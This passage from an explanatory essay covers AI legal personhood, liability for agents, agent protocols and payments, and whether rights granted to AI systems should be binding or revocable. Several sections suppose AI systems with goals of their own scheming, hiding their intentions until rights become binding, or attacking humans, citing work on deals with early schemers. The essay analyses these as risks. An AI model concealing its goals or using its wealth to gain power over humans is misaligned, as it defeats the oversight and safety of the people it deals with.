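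Sponsors of these bills banning AI personhood have a serious reason for them. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", but legislators could prevent that without banning personhood by keeping developers liable. AI Frontiers suggests narrower bans, for example on AI systems voting or having access to bank accounts.

Laws that declare whether AI systems are conscious are harder to defend than rules about who pays for accidents, which don't need to settle that question. Ohio's bill and Missouri's *HB 1769* would both declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law. In a survey that the Regulatory Review cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

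### Companies that AI systems run

AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws do not say whether a company, which is a legal person, may be run by agents that are not legal persons. An AI system that cannot own property in Idaho might therefore be able to control it through a company. Liebman cites the legal scholar Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal status of companies that AI operates.

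Argentina's government has sent Congress a bill that would replace the 1972 company law and create a category for companies operated by AI agents, making them explicitly legal. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that human shareholders would be optional. But even the most autonomous kind of company would need a human representative to sign certain documents, and a human founder with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The company would hold the rights, debts and assets, and the AI system would not become a legal person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*.

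The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that it would be unclear who was responsible for an AI-run company's decisions. President Javier Milei replied that regulators would find it easier to control a named company than unidentified software. In a longer reply, the president's office (Presidencia de la Nación) argued that if AI-run firms are riskier, there is more reason to give them legal personality, because victims can then identify the assets behind the activity. This is a good answer about compensation, provided the company has enough assets, but it does less to address deterrence because an algorithm can't be deterred by the threat of prison.

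The bill reached the Senate in June, and legislators from several parties said privately that they would not support autonomous companies, according to Río Negro's *La alerta global por la IA llegó al Congreso*. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, said her side wanted to require legally responsible humans, so the proposal that goes furthest towards AI-run companies is moving back towards human owners and managers. If it did pass, it might have effects abroad, because courts usually recognise foreign companies. An Argentine firm run by AI agents might be able to sue in Utah, even though Utah would refuse to recognise the agents themselves.

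### Who answers for an agent's contracts and mistakes

Courts have mostly treated AI systems as part of the business that uses them. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia decided a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

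Suppliers can be responsible too. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. Kolt notes that new California and New York laws on advanced models refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The laws impose their duties on the developers.

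These rules become less certain as agents act more freely. Hadfield and Koh explain that under ordinary agency law, people are liable only for what their agent had, or appeared to have, authority to do. Suppose someone tells a shopping agent to buy printer ink and it signs a two-year office lease. The landlord would have to show that she authorised this or gave him reason to think she had. Otherwise, he might have no claim against her, and he could not sue the agent.

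Making an AI agent a legal person would not necessarily remove its owner's liability. In Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Forrest, a former federal judge, says the owner's liability would depend partly on whether the agent's conduct was within the parent company's expectations.

### How agents connect to services and to each other

Developers are building the systems that AI agents use while legislators debate what agents are. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that lets an AI system use outside tools and data. A calendar service publishes a list of actions such as "find a free hour", and any assistant that supports MCP can call them. Connecting ten assistants to fifty services would require developers to write 500 custom connections, but a common format reduces that to 60, one for each assistant and each service.

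Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft later added it to their products. In December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers offering tools through it. Anthropic then gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. The founding companies can still influence the standard, but none owns it.

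The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI agents to systems built for humans. When an agent opens someone's calendar, it normally uses permission that the person granted through their own account, so the service still deals with a human customer.

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets AI agents send each other tasks. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to contact it, and other agents can use it without seeing how it works. For example, a travel agent could ask a hotel's agent for a room with no human present on either side. Google released A2A in April 2025 and passed it to the Linux Foundation that June. More than 100 companies supported it by then, though a list of supporters is weaker evidence of use than working servers.

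A2A could support either shared or separate institutions for humans and AI systems. Its agents run on ordinary web servers, which companies own and pay for. But agents without owners could also use it to trade with each other, since A2A does not require a legal person behind each agent's card.

### Identity and payment

No single identity system for agents has become standard. Many agents use their user's login, so a shop may not know whether it is dealing with the user or the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, released in October 2025, lets a shop check a digital signature to confirm that Visa has approved the agent. Developers on Ethereum, a public blockchain, have designed ERC-8004, a registry in which agents can have an identity and collect ratings from customers. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started work on standards for agents, including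 how they should identify themselves.

Visa's scheme extends a human system, because an approved company backs the agent. The Ethereum registry is closer to a parallel system, because an agent can build a reputation there without a named legal owner.

Payment systems divide in the same way. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal. Customers sign "mandates" that set out what their agents may buy. A customer might sign one that allows her agent to buy a particular pair of shoes for under $100. If the agent buys a $400 coat, her bank can compare the purchase with the mandate. The same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released a rival protocol that lets people buy from shops inside ChatGPT.

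The cryptocurrency company Coinbase took a different approach with x402, also released in 2025. When an agent requests a paid web page, the server replies with a price, and the agent pays at once in a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it for a dollar. The agent needs a digital wallet but no bank account or card. The system suits payments of a fraction of a cent, which card fees would make uneconomic.

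If the agent whose computing time never arrived had paid by card, its owner could have asked her bank to reverse the charge. A stablecoin payment is normally final, so she would need the seller's cooperation or a court. The x402 software checks a wallet's signature but not its holder's legal status, so an agent with no owner could spend money through it even in a state like Utah that denies agents the legal right to money.

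The two sides overlap in part. Google and Coinbase built an extension that lets agents make x402 payments alongside Google's protocol, so shops could end up accepting both. Stablecoins also depend on human institutions, since the issuer holds dollars and can usually freeze tokens if a government orders it to.

### Proposals for what is missing

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose systems outside the agents that would make them safer to deal with. These would link an agent's actions to its user or owner, shape how it interacts with others, and detect and repair harm. The existing protocols mostly shape interactions. The proposal adds separate channels for agents' traffic, so that a website could slow agents down without inconveniencing its human visitors. It also adds rollbacks, which would undo an agent's actions. For example, a bank could reverse every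 transfer that a hijacked agent had made in the past hour. But undoing a transfer may break a later purchase that depended on it, so someone must decide who bears that loss.

Hadfield and Koh start with registration. They point out that legal identity is an invention that developed alongside trade and cities. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce their rights. Companies today must register with a state to sue in its courts. Hadfield and Koh discuss two options for agents, an accountable owner and legal personhood, and both would need a similar register.

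Hadfield and Koh also ask how long an agent's record should last. Records support honesty because other traders can avoid known cheats. But if every customer chose the agent with the longest good record, a better newcomer might never get work, and an agent that broke one contract by accident could lose all its future work. Erasing old records would help with both problems, but it is dangerous if agents can do it themselves. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by the economist Harry Pei, in which traders can manipulate their records and cooperation always breaks down if they live long enough. Software does not age, so this is a reason to keep registers out of the agents' control.

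Hadfield argues more broadly that agents should take part in the institutions through which humans decide what behaviour is acceptable. No contract covers everything. If a lease has no clause about snow, a human tenant knows whether people in that town clear their own paths, but an agent that followed only the text would not. Hadfield wants agents to be able to find out which norms apply and follow them, instead of relying on values that developers fixed during training.

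*Altared Environments* (Trivedi and colleagues, 2025), which Hadfield co-wrote, tested part of this idea with simulated agents that gathered food in games where selfish behaviour hurt the group. The researchers added an "altar", a place where agents could learn which behaviour others ought to punish. The agents learned to use it, and cooperation became more stable. This shows that a shared institution can help agents cooperate, but the agents were simple and the rule was ready-made, so the result is only weak evidence about whether strategic agents would accept a human institution.

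Some agents might not need one. Hadfield and Koh describe a game theory result in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate even when they play the prisoner's dilemma only once. For example, each program could attack unless its opponent's code was identical to its own. Neither could gain by changing its code, because the other would then attack. Humans could not join such an arrangement, and it may be difficult for neural networks too because, as Assadi points out, they are opaque.

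*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate to solve particular problems. For example, a government could require an AI delivery agent to carry insurance and let courts seize its deposit, without giving it a vote or the right to refuse deletion. Such partial status has legal precedents. Liebman notes that ships already count as legal persons.

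Utah's ban on legal personhood for AI would be difficult to apply if AI systems were given separate bundles of rights and duties. Some legal theorists hold that anything with rights or duties is a legal person, while others hold that personhood requires a certain collection of them. Giving an AI system a single duty, such as carrying insurance, might be forbidden on the first view but allowed on the second, and the statute is unclear about which view judges should take.

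A government could also withdraw such a bundle whenever it stopped being useful, so the bundle would do little to reassure the strategic systems that Salib and Goldstein worry about.

### How firmly is each one settled?

The scores below are judgements, with the reason beside each. The cost of switching means the cost of replacing an arrangement now. That cost could rise quickly as more people come to rely on the arrangement.

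| Arrangement | Network effects | Cost of switching | Who could still change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bans on AI personhood | Low: each ban works alone, though legislators copy the wording | Low: no AI system has property or contracts that depend on them | State legislatures by ordinary majority, or courts that strike a ban down |
| Owners answer for their agents | Medium: traders everywhere expect a human or company behind each agent | Medium: contracts and insurance would need rewriting | Courts case by case, or legislatures |
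| MCP | High: every new tool benefits every assistant that supports it | Medium: thousands of servers use it, but developers can run a second format beside it | The foundation and the large AI companies |
| A2A | Medium: it is useful only if other agents support it | Low: an ordinary web connection can do the same job | The Linux Foundation project and its member companies |
| Agent identity | High once banks and shops accept one register, low until then | Low: no register dominates | Standards bodies, card companies, governments and developers |
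| Card payments with signed mandates | High: shops and banks already share the card networks | High for the card networks, low for the new rules on top | Card companies, banks and financial regulators |
| Stablecoin payments through x402 | Medium: wallets work across many sites, but buyers and sellers must both accept the tokens | Low: a site can add or drop it easily | Coinbase and other developers, token issuers, and governments that regulate issuers |

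## Should the chosen arrangement be easy or hard to undo?

Legislatures and companies could still easily change most of the current rules for AI agents. This lets people correct mistakes while nobody knows how AI systems will behave. It is a drawback if the rules are meant to give AI systems a reason to keep the peace, because a system that expects to lose its savings after the next election has little reason to obey the law until then.

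Salib and Goldstein warn that AI systems will not trust rights that humans may later abandon. But they also consider the worry that granting rights early would create a point of no return. They answer that humans would unite to override the rights if AI systems did something terrifying, and that because the rights exist to keep humans safe, overriding them for safety would be less serious than overriding a human's rights.

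That answer should reassure humans and worry AI systems. An honest system could lose everything because a system it had never dealt with launched an attack. Humans could promise to punish only the attackers, but they would have to keep that promise during the panic after an attack.

### How England made its promises believable

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because whoever made it either cannot break it or would lose by breaking it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) explains how the English government became able to make such promises.

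In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for a year at 10 percent. When the year was up he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They received no interest for the next several years and did not get their money back until 1628. The king could make rules without Parliament and dismiss judges who ruled against him, so the lenders had no remedy.

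North and Weingast think the wish to borrow again is seldom enough to make a king keep his word. A king fighting for his throne cares little about loans he may want in ten years. Rulers have also robbed lenders they could replace. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Humans might treat an AI system the same way when a newer model could do its work more cheaply.

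In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters replaced James II with William and Mary. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. The government's wealthy lenders had representatives in Parliament who could block a default. William accepted these limits partly because Parliament gave him reliable taxes for a war against France, and partly because two kings had been dethroned in forty years, which made the threat of removal credible. Parliament could not easily seize people's wealth itself, since spending needed the agreement of both Crown and Parliament and the courts were independent of both.

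Lenders responded quickly. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14 percent on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s, 6 to 8 percent by the end of that decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s.

The main criticism is that these falling rates are weaker evidence than they seem. *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. The paper concludes that financial markets do not reward such reforms in the short run.

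Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that wary lenders mostly react by lending less and for shorter periods, so the amount of lending is a better sign of their trust than the interest rate. England had no long-term funded debt until 1693, and £29.6 million of it by 1715. This is a good defence of the claim that lenders' trust increased, but it doesn't remove the worry that trust grows slowly. If people took decades to become fully confident in a reformed government, AI systems might too, however fast they think, because evidence that humans keep their promises accumulates one election at a time.

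The English case is also a problem for proposals to give AI systems economic rights without political ones. North and Weingast think lenders trusted the government because they had gained a say in its decisions. AI systems with property and no vote would be closer to the lenders of 1617, who had no such say. Human allies could partly make up for this, since banks and pension funds that had invested alongside AI systems would resist a confiscation that hurt them too. But these allies would also resist if humans had good reason to withdraw the AI systems' rights.

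### Promises to AI systems that cannot sue

A company that wants to make a deal with its own AI system has a more basic difficulty, because no court would hear the system's complaint. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that have goals of their own but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Such a system might help humans stop a more dangerous successor in return for payment. Redwood's researchers point out that the system would want better terms if it were unsure of being paid. If it thought it had a one in four chance of receiving payment, a company would have to offer $4 million to make the deal worth $1 million to it.

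Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, describes a way to use existing courts, and credits the core idea to law professor Gabriel Weil. A company would sign an ordinary contract with several humans who act as proxies for its AI system. It might promise them $10 million if the system works safely from 2026 to 2028, and they would promise the system to spend the money as it wished. A court could make the company pay the proxies, but the system would have to trust them personally because no court could enforce their promise to it.

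A trust with a written duty to serve the AI system's interests would depend less on personal honesty, but someone must be able to sue trustees who ignore that duty. American law has a model in pet trusts. Pets cannot sue either, so a court can appoint a person to enforce the trust for them.

Critics have several objections to these schemes. Proxies may be tempted to keep the money, though a neutral agent could hold it while the proxies only judged whether the AI system had earned it. A rich company could wear the proxies down in court or settle with them quietly. Lawsuits are slow, and an AI system that expected AI to transform society within a few years might doubt that any court would rule in time. One proposal is to leave disputes to a future superintelligence that humans trust, but the AI system would then have to rely on a judge that doesn't exist yet.

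Verification may be the hardest problem, because a developer controls almost everything its AI system reads and could show it a forged contract. Since developers also test AI systems in invented situations, a system would have reason to suspect that any generous offer was a test. Honoring small deals in public over several years would give later systems better evidence than any document.

None of these schemes binds the state. A legislature could ban the trust or tax away its money, as the Crown could change the law in its own favour before 1688. Proxies and trusts therefore suit a deal between one company and its systems better than one that covers a whole society. A government could hand enforcement to AI systems built to uphold the promise, as in the constitutions that Forethought describes, but humans might then never be able to correct a bad promise.

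### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They give the value of binding rights, which humans cannot withdraw, and of revocable rights, both relative to granting no rights. Binding rights are worth more than revocable ones if AI systems prove law-abiding, because the systems can make long-term plans and have more to lose by fighting. They are much worse if the systems use their wealth to gain power over humans.

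| Choice | AI systems are law-abiding | AI systems are not | Expected value at a 70% chance of good behaviour | Expected value at a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rights | +10 | −40 | −5 | +5 |
| Revocable rights | +4 | −5 | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| No rights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of good behaviour is 70 percent, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 for binding rights and +1.3 for revocable rights. Binding rights do better only if that chance is above about 85 percent.

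Now suppose AI systems don't trust revocable rights, so those rights are worth nothing. Binding rights are then worth granting whenever their value is above zero, which is the case above 80 percent. That threshold is almost the same as before, so distrust is a strong reason to avoid revocable rights but only a weak reason to grant binding ones. At 70 percent, the best choice is to grant no rights at all.

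The result changes if withholding rights is dangerous in itself, as Salib and Goldstein's model implies. If granting no rights, or rights that nobody believes in, makes conflict so likely that the option is worth −20, binding rights are the better choice whenever the chance of good behaviour is above 40 percent. People who agree about how AI systems would behave with rights could therefore still disagree about whether to grant them, because they expect different outcomes without them.

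The table also holds AI systems' good behaviour fixed, but rights are supposed to influence it. If revocable rights lead to good behaviour 70 percent of the time, binding rights would have to raise that to about 83 percent to be the better choice.

### Rights granted in stages

Humans could start with revocable rights and make them binding for systems that behave well for, say, ten years. Suppose law-abiding systems are then worth +9, slightly less than before because of the delay. If the trial period exposed every bad system with a loss of 5, the expected value at a 70 percent chance of law-abiding systems would be +4.8, higher than any option in the table.

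A strategic system could exploit staged rights by behaving well until they became binding, and the loss would then be 40 instead of 5. If a bad system had more than a one in three chance of hiding its intentions, staged rights would be worth less than rights that stayed revocable forever. The value of staged rights therefore depends on how well humans can detect hidden goals.

Humans could cheat as well, because companies that profit from AI systems' unpaid work would have a reason to keep changing the test. Lawmakers would therefore need to write the conditions in advance and let an independent body judge whether they have been met. The law on children's contracts is one model for the early stages. In most American states a child can cancel a contract that an adult must keep, and Salib and Goldstein use this rule to explain why rights should wait until a system can reliably benefit from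 them.

### Expiry dates

Rights could also lapse unless a legislature renewed them. Cox's account of England suggests that expiry dates can build trust. James II had received most of his revenue for life, but Parliament granted William the customs taxes for six months, then another six, and then for terms of one, four and five years. By Cox's estimate, Parliament could cut off about 7 percent of James's revenue and about 69 percent of William's. Parliament was willing to grant William much more because it could cut off the money if he misused it.

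AI systems would resemble the lenders when they save money, because they depend on promises that humans might break. They would be more like the king when they run a power grid or a payment system, because humans then depend on them. A legislature could therefore make their property hard to seize and have their licences to operate critical systems expire every year.

Property rights with a known end date would bring back the danger of an attack just before trade ends. An AI system's customers would also stop making long-term deals, and investors could wait to buy its assets cheaply. Politicians could demand free work in return for every renewal, much as Parliament used William's deadlines to win concessions.

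A rolling term would help. Each year the legislature could renew the rights for the next ten years. If it stopped, every system would still have nine years to sell its property and finish its contracts, though a hostile system could use that time to prepare an attack.

### Trials in one place

One state or country could grant the rights while others watched. Researchers could then compare places with and without the rights, as Anderson and Parker did for American Indian reservations.

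Companies could exploit a trial in one state by registering their agents there and trading everywhere else, exposing other states to risks they hadn't agreed to. The trial state might also come to depend on the fees. Delaware earns a large part of its budget from companies that do most of their business elsewhere, and a state that relied on such income would find it hard to call its own trial a failure.

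The AI systems would probably know that they were in a trial, which would give the dangerous ones a reason to behave. A small trial also couldn't show what would happen if AI systems owned a large part of the economy. It would be better at finding practical faults, such as courts that could not tell two copies of an AI system apart, than at predicting whether powerful systems would stay peaceful.

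### Firm for existing systems, open for new ones

Governments that reform pensions often protect people who have already retired and offer new workers less. They could treat AI systems similarly, making it very hard to take rights from systems that already hold them while remaining free to refuse new applicants. If the arrangement went badly, governments could then stop admitting systems without breaking a promise to anyone.

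Copying systems is the obvious way to exploit this design, so the law would have to limit copies or make them share one set of rights. Companies that learned registration was about to close would rush to register as many systems as they could. Existing rights-holders would also gain from keeping competitors out and might lobby against admitting new systems that deserved rights.

The systems left outside would probably be the newest and most capable, and by Salib and Goldstein's argument these are the ones that most need a reason to keep the peace. Older systems with property to defend might side with humans against the newer ones, but they might not be strong enough to help.

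Any of these designs could include compensation. A legislature might keep the power to end AI systems' right to own property but have to pay each owner the market price, from a fund it could not easily use for other purposes. The rights would then be costly to withdraw without being permanent. Payment would do little for a system that needed legal rights to use money toward its goals, since it might have no lawful way to spend the money.

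### Should the decision wait?

Waiting is attractive because people may soon learn more. In the example, someone who found out which kind of AI system she was dealing with could grant binding rights to the law-abiding kind and none to the other. The expected value of waiting to find out is +7, compared with +1.3 for granting revocable rights now. Waiting would be worthwhile unless the delay itself reduced the expected value by more than 5.7.

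Moral views may also improve with time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* raises the possibility that moral progress, like scientific progress, depends partly on new generations replacing old ones. If so, a permanent arrangement made now would lock in the judgement of people with hardly any experience of living with AI systems.

The argument against waiting is that companies and courts are already setting the default arrangements. By the time the legislature acts, changing them may be so difficult that it is unwilling to try.

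Delay would also make an offer of rights less convincing. Salib and Goldstein think early rights would show good faith because humans would be giving up their power to take all the value of a weak system's work. Once AI systems were strong enough to resist, they might think humans were making the same offer out of fear. Salib and Goldstein would therefore rather grant rights too early than too late, and they doubt that anyone will know exactly when systems are about to become dangerous.

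Lawmakers could postpone the permanent choice without letting it be settled by default. For example, they could give a ban on AI personhood an expiry date, require registers to record who controls each agent, and, until a review, limit how much property AI-run companies may hold. The law would still have to specify whether the ban continues or lapses if legislators cannot agree at the review. The side that prefers the specified outcome would then only have to block a vote.
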